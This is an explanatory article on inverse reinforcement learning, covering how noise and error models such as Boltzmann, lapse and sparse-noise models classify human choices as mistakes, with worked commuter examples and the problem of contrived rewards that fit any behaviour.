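# How inverse reinforcement learning decides which human choices were mistakes

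## Inverse reinforcement learning and why human errors matter to it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does, and the name also covers methods for doing this. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists have worked on a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s.

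In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, and an algorithm finds by trial and error the behaviour that collects the most of it. In chess the reward can simply be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is much less clear what reward to write for cleaning a table. IRL avoids this difficulty by learning the reward from people who already do the task. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and reported a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality.

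Drivers also take wrong turns and keep to old routes out of habit. A method that infers what drivers want from their behaviour has to count some turns as evidence and discount others, but the trip data does not label which are which.

### Decision processes and policies

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of someone acting step by step in a world that responds. It has a set of states (the situations the person can be in), a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each state after a given action in the current one. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the person got there. A reward function R gives a number to each combination of state and action to represent what the person wants. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward t steps away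 is multiplied by γ^t.

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, or with what probability. Its value is the sum of discounted rewards it can expect to bring in, and an optimal policy has the highest value there is. Single actions have values too. Write Q\*(s, a) for the expected total from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally ever after. Then

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the average, over the situations s′ that may follow, of the best Q\* available in s′).

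Suppose a woman walking to work comes to a fork. The street gets her to the office in two steps, and the path through the park takes three. If her only reward is 10 for arriving and γ is 0.9, the street is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the path 0.729 × 10 = 7.29, so she should take the street. If she also gets a reward of 2 for being in the park, one step away, the path is worth 7.29 + 1.8 = 9.09 and she should take that.

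The inverse learner (the system that does the inferring) observes the demonstrator's choice at the fork but is not given her reward function. Her planner is the process, with all its biases and limits, that turns her reward function (what she wants) into her policy (how she behaves). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes an IRL algorithm as inferring the reward by inverting a model of that planner. If the model is wrong, the inferred reward is generally wrong too.

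### Bayes' rule for rewards

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), argued that a typical IRL problem holds too little information for a single answer, and that the learner should spread its belief over many reward functions. Bayes' rule tells it how:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(data | R)

P(R) is the prior, the probability the learner assigns to the reward function R before using any data on behaviour. P(data | R) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that reward function would have made the recorded choices. Multiplying the two, then rescaling so that the probabilities of all the reward functions add up to one, gives the posterior P(R | data), the probability the learner assigns to R after using the recorded choices.

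The prior expresses general knowledge about what people want. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a flat prior for a learner with no such knowledge, one concentrated near zero when most situations probably do not matter to the person, and one with peaks at the high and low ends when the person is probably pursuing a few goals.

The likelihood of a reward function depends on how the world works as well as on how the person chooses. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, show that the transition probabilities multiply the likelihood of every reward function by the same factor, so they cancel when reward functions are compared. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same step. What remains is the probability of each of the person's choices, given what she wants. Calculating these probabilities requires an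 error model, which is an assumption about how people's choices depart from the optimal ones. A mistake is a choice that is not optimal under the person's own reward function.

The woman at the fork shows how much this matters. Suppose the learner starts with an 80 per cent probability that she cares only about the office and a 20 per cent probability that she also likes the park. Under its error model, people take the better route nine times in ten. One morning she takes the path. An office-only walker would do that with probability 0.1 and a park-lover with probability 0.9. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.08 and 0.18, so the probability that she likes the park rises to 69 per cent. A second morning on the path raises it to 95 per cent.

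A second learner starts with the same prior and is given the same two walks, but its error model assumes that people take the better route only six times in ten. It puts the probability that she is a park-lover at 36 per cent, so its best guess is that she wants to get to work and took the wrong route twice.

The two learners would agree after more mornings, since the second also comes to favour the park-lover on the fourth. But both could be wrong. She may care only about reaching the office and take the path because she wrongly believes that roadworks still close the street. Each further morning would then strengthen the wrong conclusion, because neither error model allows for a person who makes the same mistake every day for the same reason.

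### Rewards that fit even a perfect agent

IRL is ambiguous even when the agent always acts optimally. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes the causes of this ambiguity. A constant reward function, such as zero everywhere, makes all behaviour optimal, so no observation of the agent can rule it out. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding the same amount in every situation, also doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four situations represent the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

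Observing an agent in a single environment may also not be enough to tell what it values. Ramachandran and Amir give the example of an agent that keeps returning to one situation, where chance determines whether it stays or moves to one of two others. The agent might value any of the three.

Much of this ambiguity does no harm. Skalse and colleagues propose a test: if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use, the learner need not know which is true. For someone who only wants an optimal policy, any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one is good enough. When one environment reveals too little, the learner can watch the agent in others. Amin and Singh prove that a learner free to choose the environments can recover the reward as fully as theory allows, up to units, in a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically.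 *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, for agents whose choices contain a particular kind of randomness, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant.

Errors create a different kind of ambiguity. Every reward function that fits a perfect agent implies that it chose correctly, but the two accounts of the woman at the fork differ on whether she did, and therefore on how to help her. A car should take the street if she only wants to reach the office, but not if she loves the park. Watching her in other towns helps less here than it did for Amin and Singh, because her planner, including its false beliefs, stays the same. A later impossibility theorem shows that the learner also cannot solve the problem by picking the simplest account.

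### Why not just copy the behaviour

An alternative is imitation learning, which trains a machine to do what the person does without inferring rewards. It requires no assumption that the person acts well.

Ramachandran and Amir argue for learning a reward function rather than a policy because a reward function is shorter and more robust. When the environment changes, the machine can work out a new policy from the old reward. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with so little variation that past behaviour gives almost no guide to what people would do under a low tax. Economists could compute an answer by first estimating what Danish car owners want.

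Another reason to infer what a person wants, rather than only predict what they will do, is that a perfect predictor reproduces the person's errors. A model trained on a weak chess player's games will blunder where he would have, and better training will make it copy his blunders more faithfully. A machine that has inferred that he wants to win can play better than he does. But to infer this from games in which he keeps losing his queen, it must have treated those losses as mistakes. To do better than the demonstrator, a machine needs some way to decide which of the demonstrator's choices to disregard.

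Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis report that their method accurately recovered the preferences of agents whose behavior did not best serve those preferences, then found policies that served those preferences better than the agents' own. The method assumed that the agents were nearly optimal and that their departures from the optimum followed a simple formula. The researchers supplied this view of which choices to disregard rather than having the method discover it.

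### The easy goal inference problem

In 2015 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), considered how far a learner could get without being given a model of human error. To isolate that question, he removed every other difficulty. The learner has unlimited computing power and the complete human policy, a lookup table of what the person would do after any possible sequence of observations. It must then find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano called this the easy goal inference problem. He considered it unsolved, with very little progress on the general case, and thought it very hard even for a person making simple decisions in a toy universe.

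More data or computing power would not help, because they improve predictions and the table already contains every prediction. It includes the morning on which someone tells the woman that the street is open and she takes it. To us, that row shows what she wants. But the learner needs a further reason to read it that way, because a contrived reward that favours the park until somebody mentions the roadworks, and the street from then on, fits the whole table just as well.

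Machine learning normally treats a more accurate model as a better one, but Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". Whatever IRL can add comes from its explicit model of the person's mistakes, which specifies what to discard from the human policy and, by implication, what to keep. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought. Accuracy is no guide to choosing an error model, because two different ones can predict the same behaviour when paired with different reward functions.

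He also doubted that anyone could write down a good model of human error. The models in use were simple, such as noise in the learner's observations or random choice that favours better actions, whereas human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. The most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimizing is something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone wanted to know. He thought, without offering proof, that describing how people fall short of their goals would probably be no easier than describing human behaviour in full. He allowed that cognitive scientists might yet find an answer, but thought they were more likely to say that the question was not well defined.

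Christiano conceded that IRL works in a narrow enough domain, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. Driving from one place to another is such a domain, and the Google Maps result fits that description well. Designing a city, running a company and setting good policy probably are not narrow enough, because those decisions affect everything else.

The assumption he objected to is still standard. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) write that IRL assumes the human is approximately optimal, and they call this a big limitation when people are still learning what to do.

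Not everyone thought the problem was hard. Jacob Cannell had proposed defining a machine's goals indirectly, as the component that best explains human actions within a larger model trained on human behaviour. He and Christiano discussed the problem in 2015 in the comments on Kaj Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015), a LessWrong post about giving AI systems concepts similar to human ones. Christiano replied that any such plan has to solve the easy goal inference problem first, and that he had seen no meaningful progress on it.

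Cannell found it "pretty tractable". He wrote that, given unlimited computing power and perfect data, predicting the human's decisions takes one or two lines of code. Extracting a separate utility function, his term for the reward, that one could give to a more powerful AI would take perhaps a few hundred lines, to describe the extra structure the models must have. Later in the thread he recalled the claim as a hundred lines of mathematics.

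## Noise models and how they mark a decision as a mistake

The most common error models treat mistakes as noise. They assume that a person knows which action is best for her and usually takes it, and that chance explains the times she doesn't. Some make serious mistakes much rarer than minor ones, while others make the two equally likely. The choice of model affects which of her decisions an inverse learner gives less weight.

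### Slack in max-margin methods

An early way of tolerating mistakes uses no probabilities. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted mobile robots to plan routes as an expert would. They describe each route y by a list of features f(y), such as how much of it runs uphill or through vegetation, and score it as w·f(y), where w is a list of weights that serves as the reward function. The method looks for weights under which the expert's route outscores every other route by a margin L(y), which is larger for routes that differ more from the expert's.

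An imperfect expert can make this impossible. Each demonstrated route yᵢ therefore gets a slack variable ζᵢ, the amount by which it may fall short:

w·f(yᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ w·f(y) + L(y), for every route y.

The method then picks the weights that minimise ½‖w‖² plus a penalty on the slacks or on their squares. With squares, one large detour adds a larger penalty than several small ones with the same total slack, so the method shifts the weights further to treat it as less of a mistake.

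Slack is only a rough sign of a mistake. Suppose the expert's route scores 8, the only alternative scores 9, and the margin is 2. The slack is 3, and the expert chose the worse route under these weights. If the alternative scores 7 instead, the expert chose the better route, but there is still a slack of 1 because the route scores only 1 higher and the margin is 2.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the method has serious drawbacks when no single reward function makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They pointed out that this often happens with imperfect demonstrators. It also happens when the planner's map leaves out something the demonstrator could see. The slack looks the same in both cases, and because it is not a probability, a learner cannot use it in Bayes' rule.

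### The Boltzmann model

The standard noise model makes better actions exponentially more probable:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / (the sum of exp(β Q\*(s, b)) over all available actions b).

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 she chooses completely at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best action. Ramachandran and Amir describe β as how confident the learner is in the person's ability to choose well.

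With two actions, only the difference in value matters, and the odds in favour of the better one are exp(β × difference). For the woman at the fork who only wants to reach the office, the street was worth 8.1 and the path 7.29. With β at 1 she takes the street 69 per cent of the time, and with β at 3 she takes it 92 per cent of the time. If the path were worse by 3 instead of 0.81, she would take the street 95 per cent of the time even with β at 1. Under this model, mistakes are rarer the more value they lose, so a choice that appears to lose a lot of value is strong evidence that the learner has the wrong reward function.

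Ziebart and colleagues arrived at a similar formula from a different starting point. They wanted to learn what taxi drivers care about from the roads they use. Many probability distributions over routes have the same average features as the recorded trips, and some favour particular routes for no reason that the features can explain. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits to nothing beyond matching those averages. When the driver's actions have certain outcomes, it takes this form:

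P(route | θ) = exp(θ·f(route)) / Z(θ),

where θ is the list of reward weights and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. To fit the weights, the algorithm raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the recorded trips than the model predicts, lowers it if the feature is less common, and stops when the two agree.

This formula assigns noise to whole routes, whereas Ramachandran and Amir assign it to single actions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The route model gives each route a probability of one third. In the action model, the driver first chooses between two roads, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. If a driver used all three routes equally often, a learner using the action model would infer that the driver had some preference among them.

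To compare the models, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described every route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On 53.0 per cent of the 7,403 test trips, the maximum-entropy model's predicted route matched at least 90 per cent of the distance driven. The figure was 50.8 per cent for the best version of the action model, 46.6 per cent for the max-margin method, and 43.1 per cent for predicting the fastest route.

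That tests prediction but doesn't show which drivers made mistakes. A driver who left the predicted route may have chosen a poor road, or may have had a reason that none of the 22 features captures.

### Lapses and sparse noise

In the lapse model, the person takes the best action except when her attention fails. With a small probability ε she picks at random from the k available actions, so that

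P(a | s, R) = 1 − ε + ε/k if a is the best action, and ε/k if it is not.

With two roads and ε at 0.2, she takes the better road nine times in ten, no matter how much worse the other road is. Similarly, a driver talking to a passenger is as likely to miss an important exit as a trivial one.

The two models differ most over a single disastrous choice. Suppose an action is worth 20 less than the best one. Under the Boltzmann model with β at 1, its probability is about two in a billion, so the learner will favor almost any other reward function over one that makes the choice a mistake. Under the lapse model, the probability is still 0.1, and a few ordinary choices are enough to outweigh it.

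Random actions can also have a purpose, such as exploring the environment. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly exclude a demonstrator who sometimes acts at random for this reason, although her behaviour would fit the lapse formula. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis mention another alternative, a prior on how far the person's whole policy falls short of the optimum.

Zheng, Liu and Ni's *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (2014) considers data in which most demonstrations are good and a few are very bad. It gives every action its own reliability r between 0 and 1, which replaces β in the Boltzmann formula. An action's influence on the inferred reward falls from full when r is near 1 to almost none when r is near 0.

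These reliabilities aren't known in advance, so the learner needs a prior that puts nearly all of them close to 1 but allows a few close to 0. Zheng and colleagues write r = exp(−u²) and give u a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The reliability is 1 at u = 0 and about 0.02 at u = 2. A Gaussian distribution has thinner tails, which make reliabilities near 0 less probable, so a bad demonstration keeps some of its influence. The algorithm alternates between estimating how reliable each action is under the current reward function and re-estimating the reward function with those reliabilities, until the estimates settle.

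The first test of the method used simulated agents crossing a grid where each square has a cost. One trajectory in ten came from an agent with a reliability of about 0.1, and the rest from agents at about 0.9. The method did better than both its Gaussian variant and Ramachandran and Amir's original method on all four measures, which covered the error in the inferred rewards, the ranking of actions and the detection of bad trajectories.

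The second test used taxi data from Shenzhen, with about 500 road segments and more than 3,000 trips. Zheng and colleagues assumed that a driver with a passenger tries to reach the destination efficiently. For 10 per cent of the training data, they used trips without a passenger and trips that people had labelled as apparent detours. The method again predicted ordinary trips better than the other two, and on data from four different days it was better at identifying the empty taxis.

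But the driver of an empty taxi isn't making a mistake by taking a winding route, which may be a very good way to find a passenger. A fraudulent driver who takes a detour to raise the fare, another of the paper's examples, may also be acting optimally under his own reward function. The method finds trips that don't fit the reward function behind most of the data. Whether these trips are mistakes depends on whether their drivers had that reward function too, and the method assumes an answer without testing it.

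### The probability that a choice was a mistake

Maximum-entropy IRL and its relatives usually report a reward function and stop there. A Bayesian learner can go further and calculate the probability that any particular choice was a mistake. Suppose for a moment that it knows the person's reward function R. It can then compute Q\* and check whether some other action had a higher value, so no uncertainty about the choice remains. In reality it has only a posterior over reward functions, and it adds up the part of that posterior under which the choice was wrong:

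Given the data, the probability that choosing action a in state s was a mistake is the sum of P(R | data) over every reward function R under which a is not optimal in s.

The noise model affects this sum only through the posterior, where it determines how much each choice counts for or against each reward function. A lapse isn't always a mistake, since a driver who picks a road at random may still pick the best one.

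Take a commuter who can drive to work on a fast road or a slow, scenic one. On four mornings she takes the fast road three times and the slow road once. The learner considers two reward functions: "time", under which the fast road is better, and "scenery", under which the slow road is better. Its error model is that she takes the road she prefers with probability 0.9, independently each morning. Then

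P(data | time) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0729

P(data | scenery) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0009.

If the learner starts with even priors, the posterior probability of "time" is 0.0729 / (0.0729 + 0.0009), or 0.988. The slow morning is a mistake only under "time", so the probability that it was a mistake is also 0.988. For each fast morning, that probability is 0.012.

Suppose there is good reason to think that people in this town love scenery, so the learner starts with a prior of 99 to 1 in favour of "scenery". Multiplying the likelihoods by 0.01 and 0.99 gives 0.000729 for "time" and 0.000891 for "scenery", so the posterior probability of "time" is 0.45. Each fast morning is now a mistake with probability 0.55. Her four choices are the same as before, but the learner now assigns a higher probability to her being wrong on three of the days than on one.

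The data are 81 times more likely under "time" than under "scenery", so "scenery" becomes the more probable reward function only when its prior odds exceed 81 to 1. With prior odds of 99 to 1, the probability of "time" is 0.45, and one more fast morning would raise it to 0.88. The three fast mornings are all mistakes under "scenery" and all correct under "time", so with this prior the expected number of mistakes in four mornings is 2.1, although the error model assumes a rate of one in ten.

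The result also depends on which candidate reward functions the learner considers. If the learner adds a third, "indifferent", under which both roads are equally good and she picks either with probability 0.5, her four mornings have a likelihood of 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, under it, not far below their likelihood under "time". If all three candidates start out equally probable, "time" ends at 0.53 and "indifferent" at 0.46. The probability that the slow morning was a mistake falls from 0.988 to 0.53, because neither road is a mistake under "indifferent".

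### Why β and the size of the reward are hard to separate

The example fixed the commuter's reliability at 0.9. In the Boltzmann model, her reliability depends on β multiplied by the difference in value between the roads, and that product has to be 2.2 to give 0.9. She might gain 2.2 units from the fast road and have a β of 1, or gain 22 units and have a β of 0.1. In the second case she cares much more about time but is much worse at acting on it.

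The learner cannot tell from her driving which is true. If every reward is ten times larger, every Q\* is ten times larger too, as Ramachandran and Amir note. Dividing β by ten then restores every choice probability. Watching her on other roads doesn't help if β stays the same, because the same substitution works there too. If she is careful on some days and tired on others, the learner can work out the ratio of her two β values but not their sizes.

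This ambiguity doesn't change how the roads rank, so the same mornings count as mistakes, but it does change how serious those mistakes appear. Determining whether a mistake lost her two units of reward or twenty requires information from outside the data, such as a prior on the size of rewards. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis put priors on both the reward function and β, and infer the two together.

Another solution is to give people a task where the reward is already known and see how well they do. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues used this method in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023) to test how much a wrong β matters. Earlier researchers had often fixed β at 1 or another value. Ghosal and colleagues ran simulated people through small grid worlds in which the colours of the squares determined the reward. For each person, they collected five pieces of feedback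 on each of four known reward functions and chose the β that best fitted the answers. They then collected five pieces of feedback on an unknown reward function and compared 1,000 candidates for it.

They fitted β separately for demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, and a person's decision about when to stop a robot. When the simulated people were very noisy, reward inference was much better with the fitted β than with the default of 1, and about as good as with the true β. Overestimating people's reliability harmed reward inference far more than underestimating it.

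A high β leaves little room for mistakes. If someone chooses between two options and picks the one whose reward is lower by 1, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of 0.27 when β is 1, but only 0.007 when β is 5. At the higher value, one such mistake is enough to make the true reward function look almost impossible. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the true reward function's likelihood falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A β that is too low mostly leaves the learner less certain than it could be, so they advise erring on the low side when no good estimate is available.

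They also argue, less convincingly, that when a person always chooses optimally, the true reward function has the highest possible likelihood whatever β the learner assumes. The proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. Suppose β is 1 and the true values of two options are 1 and 0. The true reward function gives the first option a probability of 0.73, but a reward function with values of 2 and 0 makes that choice more likely, at 0.88. The simulations don't depend on this argument.

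A fitted β also helped with some simulated people whose errors were not random, such as those who gave too little weight to later rewards, but it did not help with over-optimistic ones. Even where it helped, a learner with a fitted β often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias, so systematic biases need their own error models.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method on seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery. To infer each reward function, they used a β fitted on the other four. Fitting β improved inference from the demonstrations but made no difference for the comparisons, where people made few mistakes. The gain was especially large when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request, since it can use the fitted β to identify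 people who are bad at demonstrating and ask them for comparisons instead.

Seven people is a small sample, and the method depends on being able to tell people what to want. That is easy with coloured squares, but nobody can give a commuter a known taste for scenery. Much of the theory still takes β as given. For example, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume in their main results that the learner knows β. They report that a wrong value adds to their guarantees an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal.

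### Mistakes that people make most of the time

Noise models work on the commuter because she rarely makes her apparent mistake. Suppose instead that she wants to save time but, out of habit, takes the slow road on six mornings in ten. The learner still assumes that she takes the road she prefers nine times in ten. Each slow morning multiplies the odds in favour of "scenery" by 9, and each fast morning divides them by 9, so ten typical mornings favour "scenery" by 81 to 1. Even a learner that begins a million to one in favour of "time" will favour "scenery" after a little over thirty mornings, and will then count her fast mornings as the mistakes.

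The same thing happens in every situation at once if the reward function is free to differ from one situation to the next. The equation for Q\* can be turned around:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (the average, over the situations s′ that may follow, of the best Q available in s′).

For any action values Q, this formula gives a reward function that produces them. A learner can therefore set Q so that the Boltzmann model exactly reproduces how often the person takes each action in each situation. No reward function can fit the data better. The action with the highest value in each situation is then the one she takes most often.

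With enough data, the learner arrives at the modal human policy, which is to do in each situation what the person most often does there. This is only slightly better than copying the person. If a chess player loses his queen to a certain trap in one game out of five, the modal policy avoids the trap, but if he falls for it in most games, the learner infers that he wants to lose his queen in that position. The lapse model gives the same result, because it also fits best when the most frequent action is the right one. So does sparse noise, because the method looks for a few exceptions and a habit makes up most of the data.

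A learner can do better if it must fit the same reward to choices in different situations. Ziebart and colleagues gave every mile of interstate the same weight, wherever it was and wherever the driver was going. A driver's choices in one part of Pittsburgh therefore affected what the model inferred about his choices in another.

Suppose the commuter passes ten forks, each with a fast road and a scenic one, and the learner sees her at each fork ten times. At nine of them she takes the fast road nine times out of ten. At the tenth, out of habit, she takes the scenic road eight times out of ten. If the learner treats the tenth fork separately, the odds are 9⁶, or about 530,000 to 1, that she prefers the scenery. If the learner has to explain all ten forks with one preference, it counts 83 fast choices against 17 scenic ones, and the odds are about 10⁶³ to 1 that she prefers to save time. It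 then classes the eight scenic drives at the tenth fork as mistakes, even though she usually takes the scenic road there.

This works only if the forks are alike in what matters to her. If the slow road at the tenth fork passes her son's school and no feature records this, the model will count a real preference as noise, just as it would a habit, because her choices at the other nine forks outweigh it. Fitting one reward to several people has the same effect. Ziebart and colleagues fitted a single set of weights to all 25 drivers, so a taste that only one of them had would have counted as noise.

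More detailed features reduce this danger but also weaken the vote. A reward as detailed as the one in Google Maps can fit many more local exceptions than one with 22 features. With a feature that applies only to the tenth fork, the learner can recognise the commuter's reason for driving past the school. But if she has no such reason, the learner will again mistake her habit for a preference.

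## Rewards contrived to make every choice look right

A single feature that applied only to the tenth fork made the commuter's habit look like a preference. If the reward function can have a separate feature for every occasion, it can make every mistake of hers look like a preference. Christiano described such a reward function in the 2015 discussion under Kaj Sotala's post.

Cannell wrote his plan as four lines of mathematics: a model of how the world changes, a reward for each situation, the action values that follow from these, and a policy that always picks the action with the highest value. He then noticed that nothing in these lines separated the world model from the reward, so the learner could set the reward to 1 everywhere and put everything else into the world model.

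Christiano answered that they could also substitute for each other in subtler ways. In Cannell's plan, a situation is the whole history up to that moment, which includes the action just taken. So the reward can be

R = 1 if the last action matches the one the learner predicts for the human, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that maximises this reward does whatever the learner predicts the person will do. If the predictions are perfect, the reward fits the person's behaviour perfectly, and none of their actions is a mistake by its standard.

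Similar rewards appeared in earlier work on perfect agents. Cao and colleagues mention a pathological one that is positive for the observed action in each situation and zero for all others. It does little harm when the agent is perfect, because maximizing it in the environment where the learner watched the agent produces the right actions. When the demonstrator is a person who makes mistakes, maximizing it also reproduces those mistakes.

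### Three explanations of the same record

Suppose the learner now has a dated record of 100 of the commuter's mornings. She took the fast road on 90 of them and the slow road on 10.

One explanation is that she wants to save time and plans perfectly, but a single slow morning rules that out. If the learner instead assumes she slips once in a thousand mornings, the probability of her record, with 10 slow mornings out of 100, is about 9 × 10⁻³¹. Another explanation is that she wants to save time but errs one morning in ten. The probability is then 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is still tiny but some 16 orders of magnitude higher.

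With a contrived reward, she plans perfectly and wants the fast road on 90 of the dates and the slow road on the other 10. The record then has a probability of 1, which is more than 100 trillion times its probability under the explanation with natural errors.

Christiano made the same comparison in general terms, writing that a model of a human as a perfect agent "will lose Bayes points all over the place", whereas the contrived reward can fit the data as closely as one likes. The learner therefore has to rely on the prior to reject the contrived reward, and he thought it would also have to give the data less weight than usual.

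### Noise models reproduce any behaviour

Expecting noise does not prevent this. The Boltzmann model can match any pattern of choices exactly if the reward is free to differ from one situation to the next, and there is a simple formula for a reward that does it. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, however small, and let

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) / β.

The proof is shortest in a variant of the model that allows for the person's future choices being noisy too. Where the ordinary equation for Q\* takes the value of the best action in the next situation, this "soft" version uses a smoothed maximum:

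V(s) = (1/β) × log (the sum of exp(β Q(s, a)) over all actions a)

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the average of V(s′) over the situations s′ that may follow).

The probability of an action is exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). Now suppose that V is zero in every situation. Then

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) = log π(a | s) / β, so exp(β Q(s, a)) = π(a | s)

V(s) = (1/β) × log (the sum of π(a | s) over all actions a) = (1/β) × log 1 = 0.

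The assumption is consistent, and the model gives each action the probability it has under π. Cao and colleagues prove that no other values of V solve the equations for this reward.

The original Boltzmann model, which uses Q\*, needs a slightly different reward. Dividing π(a | s) by the probability of the most likely action in that situation, before taking the logarithm, gives that action a reward of 0. Every situation then has a value of 0 again, and the model reproduces the policy.

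With β at 1, the soft reward for a road is the natural log of the fraction of times a commuter takes it. If she takes the fast road nine times in ten, the fast road gets −0.11 and the slow one −2.30. At the tenth fork, where she took the scenic road eight times in ten out of habit, the scenic road gets −0.22 and the fast one −1.61, so the formula treats her habit as a preference. The same formula also works for someone who picks actions by rolling loaded dice.

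This is only one of many rewards that fit. Cao and colleagues show that the learner can choose any value v(s) for each situation, add it to the reward there, and subtract γ times the average v of the situations that follow. This operation, called potential shaping, moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing the policy. With n situations, the learner can choose n numbers freely. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove in a more general setting that no other rewards fit. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, except that the reward can also change for events with zero probability under the person's policy.

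If the soft model describes the commuter correctly, her real reward also belongs to this family, and more data from the same environment cannot distinguish it from the log-policy reward. Belomestny and colleagues use a least-squares rule to choose one member of the family, but they note that this does not remove the ambiguity.

Cao and colleagues point out that setting v to zero means assuming the demonstrator is myopic. The commuter would then get her reward from turning onto the fast road, and arriving early would add nothing to it.

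A learner can also end up with these rewards without anyone contriving them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, wanted a prior for a learner that knows nothing about the demonstrator. They show that a flat prior over rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more probable than others before the learner sees any data, so they construct priors that make all policies equally probable. They then average all the rewards that fit. For a perfect agent, the rescaled average is Christiano's reward, which is 1 for the demonstrator's action and 0 for any other in every situation the demonstrator visited. For the soft model, the average is the logarithm of the policy.

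Lazzati and Metelli present this as a sensible compromise when nothing else is known. They prove that an agent planning with the average scores as high on the true reward as any agent could in the original environment. The proof assumes that the learner has the right model of the demonstrator's errors, which is in doubt when the demonstrator is human.

### A hundred mornings

The usual way to rule out contrived rewards is to use a prior that favours short descriptions. But once it accounts for the slow mornings, the explanation "she wants speed and sometimes errs" turns out to be no shorter than a list of ten exceptional dates, even though the list looks long and arbitrary.

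Description length makes the two comparable. Something with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to write down, so halving the probability adds one bit. Suppose the learner doesn't know how often the commuter errs and considers every error rate between 0 and 100 per cent equally probable. Averaged over all these rates, the probability of her record is

1 / (101 × C(100, 10)),

where C(100, 10), about 17 trillion, is the number of ways to choose 10 mornings out of 100. That comes to 50.6 bits.

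Under the contrived reward, "she wants speed except on these ten dates", the record follows with certainty, so encoding it takes no further bits. All the bits go to describing the exceptions. Their number could be anything from 0 to 100, so stating it takes log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits. Saying which ten dates they are takes log₂ C(100, 10), or 44.0 bits. The total is log₂(101 × C(100, 10)), which is again 50.6 bits.

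The tie is exact for any number of mornings and exceptions. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (2016) gives the general result that two models lead to the same distribution when both start from a uniform prior. One model generates each yes or no at random, at an unknown rate. The other first fixes the number of yeses and then places them.

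The result depends a little on how the learner encodes the error rate. If the learner has to name one of 101 possible error rates and then describe the record using that rate, the noise explanation takes 53.6 bits, which is more than the list takes. Averaging over the rates removes the need to name one, which is one reason *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls the Bayesian method superior in a sense to this kind of two-part description.

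Watching her for longer doesn't break the tie. After 1,000 mornings with 100 slow ones, both explanations take about 474 bits. Comparing their predictions for the next morning doesn't help either. Under the noise explanation, the chance that morning 101 will be slow is 11 in 102. The exceptional-dates explanation doesn't specify whether morning 101 is one of those dates, but if its prior is extended to longer lists in the same way, it also gives 11 in 102.

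So the learner finishes with the odds it started with, however many mornings it observes. If it started with even odds between noise and exceptional dates, the probability that any particular slow morning was a mistake is 0.5. If it started at 9 to 1 in favour of noise, the probability is 0.9.

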